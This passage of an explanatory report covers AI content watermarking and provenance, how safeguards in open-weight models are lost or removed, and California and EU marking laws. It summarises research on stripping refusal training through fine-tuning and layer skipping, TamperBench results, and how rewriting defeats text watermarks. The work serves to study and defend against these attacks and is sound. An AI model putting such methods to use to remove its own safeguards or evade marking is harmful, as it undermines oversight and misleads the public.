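In a single round where "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "grey" wins only if the software draws it twice. That happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, so "overcast" wins 75% of the time. The scores may be reversed after different preceding words, so over many sentences each word still appears about half the time.

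The detector uses the key to calculate the score of each word in a passage. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, while marked text in this one-round example averages 0.625. The two candidates have different scores half the time, and the winner then scores 1 in 75% of cases. Both candidates score 1 a quarter of the time, so the winner does too. The average is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.625.

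A short passage doesn't provide enough evidence to tell marked text, which scores about 0.625 per word choice on average, from unmarked text, which scores about 0.5. Over 20 word choices, the expected totals are about 12.5 and 10, but chance typically moves the total by about 2.2 (its standard deviation). Over 400 choices, the expected totals are about 250 and 200, and the standard deviation is only 10.

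The watermark also depends on words the model could have chosen differently. After "2 + 2 =", the model is almost certain to write "4", so the software draws "4" both times and the score makes no difference. Anthropic therefore expects factual passages and most code to carry less of the watermark than other text.

Each word's score depends on the words before it, so changing one word also spoils the scores of the next few. Heavy rewriting can therefore defeat the watermark. The Indian Express reported that within days of Anthropic's announcement, developers were sharing tools they claimed would remove it.

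Anthropic reports that watermarking had no effect on the quality of Claude's writing in its internal tests. Google DeepMind used SynthID-Text on some of its Gemini chatbot's responses and found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave answers a thumbs up or down. Quality therefore gives operators little reason to avoid the watermark, though some may not want readers to know that they used AI.

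### What Claude's watermark shows about authorship

Detecting the watermark shows that Claude probably processed the text at some point, but not who had the ideas or wrote the first draft.

| What happened | What the detector would probably find |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote a long essay | A watermark |
| A person wrote the essay and Claude translated it | A watermark, because Claude chose every word |
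| A person wrote the essay and Claude corrected the punctuation | Usually too little to detect |
| Claude wrote the essay and a person replaced every word | No watermark |
| Another company's AI wrote the essay | No Claude watermark |

A student who had Claude translate her own essay could get the same detector result as one who had Claude write it. Axios reports that even proofreading or formatting can sometimes leave a detectable mark. The Indian Express warns that employers could reject applicants unfairly and that students and researchers could face accusations merely because a detector flagged their work.

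A more accurate detector wouldn't solve this, because Claude did process the student's essay. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, makes a similar point about people who use AI because of a disability or because English isn't their first language. A label that shows only that someone used AI groups these people with those who use it to deceive.

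Detectors can also wrongly flag human-written text. In the one-round example, a detector that flags any passage scoring more than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text would wrongly flag about 2.3% of human-written passages. If a university checked 10,000 such essays, about 230 would be flagged. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations would cut the rate to about one in 30,000, but the detector would then need about 256 free word choices, instead of 64, to have an even chance of recognising marked text. If a detector's result could get somebody expelled, its operator should use a higher threshold, even though it would miss more short marked passages.

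Anthropic says nobody can use the watermark or its key to identify the user, organisation or chat that produced a text. This protects users' privacy, but it also means the watermark can't show which account produced a harmful message.

### What a missing mark means

Suppose half of 1,000 images are AI-made and 60% of those carry a detectable mark. That gives 300 marked AI images, 200 unmarked AI images and 500 real images, which are also unmarked. An unmarked image has a 200 in 700 chance of being AI-made, or about 29%. The missing mark lowers the probability from 50% to 29%, which is fairly weak evidence that the image is real.

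If half the images in a group were AI-made and 90% of those carried a detectable mark, an unmarked image would have a 9% chance of being AI-made. But the images people most want to check may be marked less often than others, because someone who plans to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark. If only 10% of the AI-made images in the group were marked, an unmarked image would have a 47% chance of being AI-made.

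Failing to find a watermark in an image does not prove that the image is genuine. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a fake photograph of US Senator Mitch McConnell on life support that spread on social media in early July 2026. Detection tools eventually identified it from an invisible watermark. A few days later, McConnell's office released a real photograph. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others reported a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove that it was genuine.

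McConnell's office could have provided better evidence by publishing a photograph with Content Credentials from the camera. The British government announced in October that it was trying out Content Credentials on some of its own material (Government Communications' *Content Credentials*). But a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since someone signed it. A genuine photograph can still have a false caption or be several years old.

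Marking more real content could make people distrust content from those who can't or don't want to mark theirs. The NSA guidance advises against automatically treating media without credentials as less trustworthy, since people may leave them out for privacy or technical reasons. But it also says that widespread use of credentials could make the public suspicious of unmarked media anyway.

### Google makes visible marks optional

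An invisible mark helps only people who check for it, whereas people can see a visible mark, such as the sparkle icon Google puts on AI-generated pictures, without a tool. In August 2026, Google announced that users would be able to turn the icon off, except in countries where the law requires it. Engadget's *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* reports that users still can't turn off SynthID or the C2PA metadata.

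Google's Josh Woodward described the change as a balance between creative control and safety. The icon is a nuisance to a designer who wants the picture for an advertisement, and people who dislike it could crop it out or switch to another generator. If the option keeps these users on a generator that adds SynthID, their pictures may carry a hidden mark that they would otherwise lack.

But someone scrolling past a convincing fake is unlikely to upload it to a detector. Without the icon, most viewers will depend on platforms to read the hidden marks and display a label, and platforms labelled only 61% of the test uploads in September. Google could have limited this loss by leaving the icon on realistic pictures of people and making it optional for everything else, though it would have needed a reliable way to tell the two apart.

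### Does digital provenance promise too much?

Provenance is the record of where content came from and how people changed it. *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a June 2026 commentary from the American research organisation RAND, warns against promising more security than provenance systems can deliver, according to Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance Assess*. RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) had already suggested that hype was hiding practical problems that had prevented wide use of watermarks for older purposes such as managing copyright.

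*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the C2PA specifications fall short. According to Rubinlake, the paper's mathematical analysis of the core protocols found that the specifications fail to meet their own claimed security goals. The paper also warns that relying on the standard too early could mislead users, platforms and policymakers. If the paper is right, some failures would remain even if every platform preserved the metadata perfectly.

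Another objection is that marks can compromise privacy, and better marks could make this problem worse. WITNESS, which generally supports AI transparency rules, published *Reclaiming trust, together*, a report on C2PA and surveillance, in July 2026. Masnick retells one of the report's scenarios, in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software adds Content Credentials because her distributors require them, and it asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. The footage could therefore reveal who she is, even though she used no AI.

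She could delete the metadata before sending the footage, but that might not protect her if the software had also added a watermark that led to a stored copy of the manifest. The designer can avoid this by leaving personal details out of the manifest unless the user chooses to add them. Anthropic's credentials, for example, record that Claude was involved in producing a file but not who was using Claude.

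Fingerprints can also reveal something about a picture to anyone who reads the manifest. Kazempourradi and colleagues used some fingerprints alone to reconstruct thumbnails with recognisable colours, layouts and types of object. Scrambling the fingerprint with a key prevented this as long as the key stayed secret, but it also lowered the DINOv2 fingerprint's success rate at identifying altered pictures from 61% to 52%.

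Supporters of marking reply that it doesn't have to work every time to be useful. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said of Reuters' test that catching even 90% of cases would be "a great leap from 0". TV Tech's *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem* concedes that provenance can't make people trust what they see, but argues that media companies need it to show where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it.

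Partial coverage is most useful when people have no strong reason to hide that they used AI. It also catches careless hoaxers, such as whoever made the fake McConnell photograph. It is much less useful against a determined attacker, who needs only one generator that adds no mark. For example, if someone who appears to be a bank's finance director requests a large payment on a video call, the bank should confirm it by calling a number it already has, whether or not it finds a watermark.

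## Building safeguards into models that others can modify

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filters and watermarking code that came with it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, see some value in publishing filters beside a model, because the filters deter people with little skill and help honest deployers prevent accidents. But only safeguards inside the weights are included in every copy, and people can change the weights too.

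The developer also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. If somebody finds a weakness, the developer can only offer a corrected version, and anyone who wants to exploit the weakness will keep the old one.

Some people remove safeguards on purpose, such as the operators SentinelLABS found running "uncensored" prompts on their own machines. Others lose safeguards by accident when they shrink a model to fit a phone or train it on their own data. A defence that prevents accidental loss may do nothing against an attacker, so a developer has to test it against both.

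### Safeguards lost by accident

An AI model passes its input through a stack of layers, each doing part of the processing. Models on phones and in cars often run with some layers skipped to save memory and power (Bernstein, 2025, *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring*).

In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) tested how skipping the later layers of an image encoder affects safeguards in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The encoder turns a picture into numbers, which a language model uses to write the answer. The language model had learned to work with output from the encoder's second-to-last layer. When the researchers gave it output from an earlier layer instead, it often answered harmful requests that it would normally refuse, even when the picture was harmless.

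They then retrained the language model on output from the earlier layers, rewarding it for safe answers. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers before and after this retraining, and how well it answered ordinary questions about pictures.

| Layer where the encoder stopped | Harmful answers before retraining | Harmful answers after retraining | Accuracy on ordinary questions before retraining |
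|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% | 45.2% | 24.8% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% | 47.5% | 47.3% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% | 21.3% | 74.1% |
| Average | 64.6% | 38.0% | 48.7% |

The third row probably matters most, because few companies would sell a product that gets most ordinary questions wrong. Retraining more than halved the rate of harmful answers in that row and hardly changed accuracy. But about one answer in five was still harmful, so Bernstein overstates the result by reporting that the retrained model "reliably refused" dangerous questions.

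These rates come from only ten harmful requests, each paired with ten pictures. On two other test sets, the average fell from 50.6% to 10.5% and from 62.7% to 42.4%. The safety classifier Llama Guard judged the answers. A later version of it made many mistakes in Jin and colleagues' tests, so all these figures are approximate.

Other ways of shrinking a model may do less damage. When Schnabl and colleagues stored the weights of Llama-3.1-8B less precisely, it gave toxic answers about as often as before. They tested only one small model and one kind of harm, so a deployer shouldn't assume the same is true of another model.

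Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) scored models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. A defence called CRL lowered the average after harmless fine-tuning to 0.26 but left the average after malicious fine-tuning at 0.85, so it gave some protection against accidental weakening but almost none against attackers.

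Deployers who lose safeguards by accident have no reason to resist a fix. A developer can publish its own tested version of the model, small enough to run on a phone, so that fewer people need to make one. It can also publish a set of test requests for deployers to run after they compress or fine-tune the model.

### How developers try to make removal harder

One defence against deliberate removal is to train the model against simulated tampering. In outline, it works as follows:

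1. The developer starts with a model that refuses harmful requests.
2. It makes a temporary copy and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker might.
3. It measures how much harmful behaviour has returned.
4. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, while trying to preserve the model's useful abilities.
5. It repeats this with other simulated attacks.

The main weakness of training a model against simulated attacks is that a real attacker may do something the developer didn't simulate. A related method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful topics scramble its internal processing. Both methods are meant to block access to knowledge the model may still have. The alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

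Researchers often measure durability by counting how many fine-tuning steps, or updates to the weights, a defence survives. The count depends heavily on how skilfully the tester attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, even the best lasted only several hundred.

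### What TamperBench found

TamperBench, first released in February 2026, is meant to make these tests comparable. Hossain and colleagues used it to try nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Two used harmless training data, six used harmful data, and one altered the model's internal signals while it was running.

For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack could seem more successful than it was, because a model that complies but often gives wrong answers is less useful to an attacker. Qwen3-8B, for example, became very compliant, but its accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

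For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74, but tampering didn't always account for the whole score. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 afterwards, so its safeguards were weak to begin with.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. The most resistant used TAR, a method that trains against simulated tampering. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few operators would choose this model, so the defence would protect very few people even if it worked better.

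The researchers themselves also applied seven defences to three models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack, in which at most 2% of the training data was harmful and training lasted no more than 64 steps. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster, it cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages, a few of them harmful, resembles this weak attacker. Defences that fail against determined attackers could therefore still be worth using to prevent accidents.

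All 21 models were fairly small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In a preliminary test of two larger ones, harmful fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B's score to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct's to 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. The researchers also tested only defences meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests, so their results don't show how well a model resists tampering if it never learned the dangerous material.

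### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is a longer-lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse requests. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats and others on unfiltered data.

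The researchers first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. In the stricter version of the filter, they discarded all the rest, including some harmless biology. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put many of them back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

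The researchers measured what the models knew with multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that doesn't show the model the choices together.

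The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking. Filtering therefore protected against accidental loss of the safeguard as well as the deliberate attacks in this study.

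However, the attacks took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $170 at an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour. A well-funded attacker could train for much longer.

Filtering also didn't stop a model from using dangerous facts it was given. A filtered model answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. A person who already has the passage could read it without the model, so this weakness matters most when the model can find or explain something the person couldn't.

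Other developers have had mixed results with filtering. Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of some test models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) reports that this cut the models' accuracy above chance on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. On a test where guessing gets 25%, for example, a fall from 55% to 45% would be a 33% reduction.

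When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model, it roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology. But halving the material is different from trying to remove it all, because a model can still learn a fact from the copies that remain.

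Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can durably limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field, but seems to work less well against tendencies such as toxic language. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, since both rely on much the same knowledge.

### Does missing knowledge guarantee resistance?

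In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged the idea that a model must be slow to learn something just because it doesn't know it now. They prove that no such guarantee can hold for all models, using a model with a single adjustable number, *a*:

1. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is always equal to *x*.
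2. The model answers *a* × *x*. The developer releases it with *a* = 0, so it always answers 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer.
3. An attacker fine-tunes it to reduce the error, ½(*a* − 1)². At *a* = 0, the slope of the error is −1.
4. One update with a step size of 1 changes *a* from 0 to 1, and the model now answers every question correctly.

The model contained no information about the answers, but its structure was already well suited to learning them. It is simpler than any real language model, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a universal guarantee.

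Rosati and colleagues also retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Rewriting a model's weights can change how fast it learns without changing its answers. They rewrote the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn slower, then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on the training material | Accuracy on new material |
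|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model eliminated its disadvantage on the training material, but closed only 8.7 percentage points of the 14.7-point gap on new material. The remaining gap could be due to chance, since results varied by several points between runs. A fuller comparison would also include a sped-up version of the unfiltered model, because an attacker would use the fastest version of either model.

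In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the original evidence of tamper resistance an artifact of how the model stored its weights. In their discussion, they more cautiously conclude that the result limits what developers can guarantee but doesn't settle whether filtering is useful. The evidence supports the cautious version. A short attack can give a misleading ranking of two models, so nobody should certify a model as tamper-resistant merely because its developer filtered the data. But a 293-step attack can't show what would happen over 10,000 steps. A direct test would repeat the longer attack on the rewritten models.

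### Testing the worst case before release

Since no defence is certain to last, a developer should find out what its model could do without safeguards before publishing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least $1 million of computing power, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers then took that role, training one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

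One biology test shows why it was necessary to test a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. The normal version scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score gave no information about what the model knew. The fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts on this test, but it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, an existing open model already scored about as well.

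In tests with SecureBio, an outside organisation, the fine-tuned model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a rival open model, with web browsing. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the rival in the same way, so the true gap may be smaller. OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also set the danger level, ran most of the tests and made the decision. A developer can make its decision more credible by letting outsiders run the attacks. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that four outside organisations tested its Inkling models before release, though the company did the worst-case fine-tuning itself.

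Other developers could use a test like this:

1. Decide who the strongest plausible attacker is, and what skills, data and money that attacker has.
2. Fine-tune the model to stop refusing, then separately to be as capable as possible in each dangerous field. Give it the tools an attacker would have, such as web search.
3. Test other likely variants, including compressed versions and combinations with other models.
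4. Compare the most dangerous variant with the best models people can already download, after giving those models the same treatment.
5. Compare it with a fixed limit as well.
6. Repeat the affected tests if the training methods, tools or form of release change.

Step 3 matters because the developer is also releasing every modified version that others could make from the model. Tse and colleagues point out that people with little skill don't have to remove safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and upload the result. If removal costs the team $50,000 and 50,000 people download the modified model, the cost is $1 per person. Making removal more expensive is therefore a weaker deterrent than it seems, unless the cost is high enough to stop everyone who might share the result.

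Step 5 is necessary because comparing new models with existing ones can let danger grow gradually. If each release is allowed to be 3% more capable than the last, ten releases can add up to a 34% increase even though each one passed the comparison.

### Deciding what to withhold

A developer that finds its model too dangerous can withhold some of the model's knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models that keep dangerous knowledge in separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off. In principle, the developer could publish the model without those modules and let approved researchers use the full version on its own servers. Anthropic, which took part in the work, hasn't tested the method on its largest models or on practical tasks. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general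 knowledge to separate.

The developer can also withhold the weights, temporarily or permanently. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommend full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable even for malicious variants. They suggest a staged or restricted release if the risk is higher but tolerable, and no release if it is unacceptable. Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model before access was widened, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

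Hosted fine-tuning is an intermediate option in which customers train the model on their own data while the developer keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can cut off access. It would suit a company that wants a model to learn its products, but not a hospital that can't let patient records leave the building. The hospital needs a copy of the weights, as does anyone who wants to use the model without an internet connection.

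Safety research also benefits from open weights. Thinking Machines notes that researchers discovered how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open models. Sirisha Rambhatla, a TamperBench researcher, calls open models "essential to AI research and accountability" even though her team broke the safeguards of every model it tested. She is quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

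An open letter from technology companies, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes a broader case for openness. It argues that closed models aren't inherently safe because they can be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed the letter, including Nvidia and Amazon. Nvidia and Amazon sell chips and hosting for open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the point about outside scrutiny is sound. It better supports letting independent researchers examine a model than letting everyone download it.

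A developer that is unsure can keep the weights private and publish them later, but it can't make published weights private again. Waiting also delays security teams that could use open models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. If they have to wait a year, attackers who already have a comparable model get a year's head start.

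## Using contracts and law to keep features in place

A developer that has released a model can't stop people from deleting the code that marks its pictures, but a contract or a law can penalize them for doing so. California and the European Union have required AI companies to mark generated content since 2 August 2026. They differ in what they expect from anyone who later handles the model or its pictures.

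### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed the Act in 2024 and rewrote much of it about eight weeks after it took effect. The rewrite, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026 and applied immediately, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).

The Act's main requirement is a latent disclosure, a hidden mark that software can read. The provider of an AI system must put one in any image, video or audio that the system creates or alters, unless the alteration is minor, such as cropping. The Act doesn't require marks in text. Under the enacted wording of SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026), the mark must identify the provider, the system and the time, and must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible. The provider must also offer a free tool that reads the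 mark, or direct users to another organisation's tool.

The original Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so a small firm with a public image generator now has the same duties as Google.

SB 1000 also changed the rule for providers that license their systems to other companies. The table compares the original rule in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) with the new one.

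| | Original rule, from 2 August 2026 | Current rule, from 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the provider grants a licence | Its contract must require the licensee to keep the system able to add the mark | It must notify the licensee of the licensee's duties under the Act |
| When it learns that a licensee has disabled the mark | It must revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, it must either end the licensee's permission or send a notice |
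| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after the provider revokes the licence | After a notice, fix the system or stop using it, and report which within 96 hours |
| If the licensee doesn't comply | The state, a city or a county can seek a court order | The provider must report the licensee to the state's Attorney General |

Under the old rule, a licensee lost its licence within four days whether it broke the mark by accident or deleted it on purpose. The new rule gives an honest licensee time to repair the fault. The provider also has less reason to avoid reporting a problem, because it can now send a notice without losing a customer.

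Providers should probably keep the old contract term even though the Act no longer requires it. The term lets a provider sue a licensee for breach of contract, while only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county lawyers can sue for penalties under the Act.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For AI providers, large platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a year-long violation would total about $1.8 million. The daily rule doesn't mention licensees, so a licensee that ignored a notice for a year could argue that it owed only $5,000. For the earlier operator who saved $1,100 a year by removing a feature, a single $5,000 penalty would change the decision only if the chance of paying it were more than 22% each year.

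### How long an unmarked generator can run

Suppose a company licenses an image model, builds an app that makes 10,000 pictures a day, and deletes the code that adds the watermark. Four months later, a journalist sends the model's provider proof of the deletion.

| Day | What happens | Unmarked pictures so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The licensee deletes the marking code | 0 |
| 120 | The provider learns about it | 1,200,000 |
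| 123 | The provider sends a notice just before its 72 hours run out | 1,230,000 |
| 127 | The licensee's 96 hours run out | 1,270,000 |

If the licensee does nothing, the provider must then report it to the Attorney General, but the Act sets no deadline for that report.

The legal deadlines account for only 70,000 of the 1.27 million pictures, so the app would still have made 1.2 million if both parties had acted instantly. If the provider had tested the app once a month, it would have found the problem after about 15 days on average, and the app would have made about 220,000 pictures.

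However, SB 1000 expressly doesn't require providers to monitor or investigate their licensees. A provider that learns of a violation and then misses its deadline by 30 days could owe $150,000, while one that never checks owes nothing under this rule, so some providers may prefer not to check. The state could remove this incentive by requiring providers to test each large licensee's output every year, which would cost little because providers already need a tool that reads their own marks.

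Journalists and researchers who audit apps can also start the 72-hour period if they send their evidence to the provider as well as publishing it. A provider that has received unmarked pictures and instructions for making more would find it hard to deny that it knew.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that an earlier draft made model developers responsible for policing licensees, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). That objection is fairly weak against a law that requires developers to act only on what they already know.

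### When the licensee has a copy of the model

If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can enforce the end of a licence immediately by cancelling the licensee's access. A licensee that has downloaded the weights loses permission to use the model when the licence ends, but still has a copy. A business with known premises and assets might stop using the model anyway to avoid a lawsuit, but someone who uses it anonymously to make fake evidence has little reason to stop.

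When a licensee has downloaded the weights, sending a notice may be more useful than ending the licence. Under SB 1000, a licensee that receives a notice must fix the system or stop using it, including any copy or modified version. The notice triggers this duty, so a provider that only ends the licence may have to rely on its contract and copyright. The safest course would be to send the notice, then end the licence if the licensee doesn't respond.

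The provider's duty to act covers only licensees it can identify. A company that signed a contract is easy to identify, but many people download open-weight models without giving a name, and they can pass copies to others. The Act therefore works best for commercial licences, where the provider already has the most control.

### Platforms, model hosts and cameras

In October 2025, California extended the Act to other parties with a bill called AB 853. From 1 January 2027, social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users will have to do the following:

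- Check the content they distribute for provenance data in a widely adopted format.
- Show users when that data reliably indicates that AI made or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it.
- Let users inspect the data, for example by downloading a copy of the file that still contains it.
- Not knowingly strip the data or its digital signature, as far as this is technically feasible.

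California's ban on removing this data should make a large difference if the state enforces it. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's 2025 test removed a video's Content Credentials. After January, a platform that knows its compression software deletes the credentials can't easily call the loss accidental. However, the ban protects only data that can't reasonably identify a particular user, so a platform is still allowed to delete a photographer's name.

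Under AB 853 as originally written, platforms had to read only standard formats, but AI providers didn't have to use those formats. The Assembly committee's analysis lists this gap as one reason for SB 1000, which requires hidden marks to comply with or work alongside widely recognised standards.

AB 853 also covers websites that offer AI models for download. From 1 January 2027, a host may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that doesn't add the required marks. This rule could apply to an open-weight model before people download it, while someone still controls the copies. But because it covers only hosts that act knowingly, they don't have to examine every model, which would be unrealistic for a host as large as Hugging Face.

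It is also unclear what a host should do with a model that adds marks as supplied but has its marking code in a separate file that anyone can delete. If a court decides that such models don't comply, hosts might have to withdraw many image generators. If it decides that they do, the rule will mainly exclude models that never had marking code.

Camera and phone makers must ensure that devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 mark photographs and recordings by default. The rule never applies to older cameras, so most genuine photographs could lack marks for years.

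Washington State has a similar law that takes effect on 1 February 2027. It exempts the sale and licensing of AI systems between businesses, as Mondaq's *What Lawyers And AI Companies Need To Know About Washington’s HB 1170* explains. This exemption is broad because most people reach a model through another company's product. TechNet asked for an exemption for business use in California too, but the enacted law doesn't include one.

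### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

The EU makes whoever supplies the finished AI system responsible for marking its output. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other systems as far as this is technically feasible, and providers may take account of cost and the limits of current technology.

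Under the EU AI Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name (Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* (2026)). A company that downloads an open-weight image model and sells an app built on it is therefore a provider, and must mark the pictures even if the model's developer never did. The app maker is responsible for its own product from the start, whereas enforcement in California depends largely on the developer finding out what its licensee has done.

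Deployers have separate duties. They must tell people when an image, video or recording is a deepfake. They must also generally disclose that AI wrote a text about a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The EU gave providers of generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to start marking their output, while providers of newer systems had to do so from the outset. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) attributes the delay to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that changed several of the Act's dates. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) points out that deployers got no such delay. For four months, a company could therefore be required to label a deepfake made with a tool whose provider did not yet have to mark its output.

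Providers don't have to mark content their systems generated before August. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude spelling checks, very short outputs such as captions, and computer code, according to the Polish news site MediaNews' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with about $1.8 million for a year of daily penalties in California. Which authority imposes the fine depends on the system. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built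 into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities cover the rest. Some have only just started, including Poland's, which gained the power to inspect and fine companies on 28 October.

### What providers had done by 2 December

Many providers had promised to comply. The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed its code of practice on marking and labelling by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission lists 95 signatories to the part for providers and 192 to the part for deployers, with some organisations on both.

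Providers seem to have made more progress on marking than on detection. In the August and September tests described earlier, nearly all files from popular generators had machine-readable marks, but about half of the companies seemed to have no public detector. Under the Commission's guidelines, a mark isn't enough if nobody can detect it. Anthropic began watermarking text from several older models a month before it had to.

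These tests can't show who complied on 2 December, since some of the systems were still within their four-month delay. They also covered popular generators, which regulators and journalists watch most closely. Luma, whose two files had only a visible watermark in September, isn't on the Commission's list of provider signatories, but it may still comply. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that companies that don't sign can use their own methods if they can show that these meet the Act's requirements.

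### The Code of Practice

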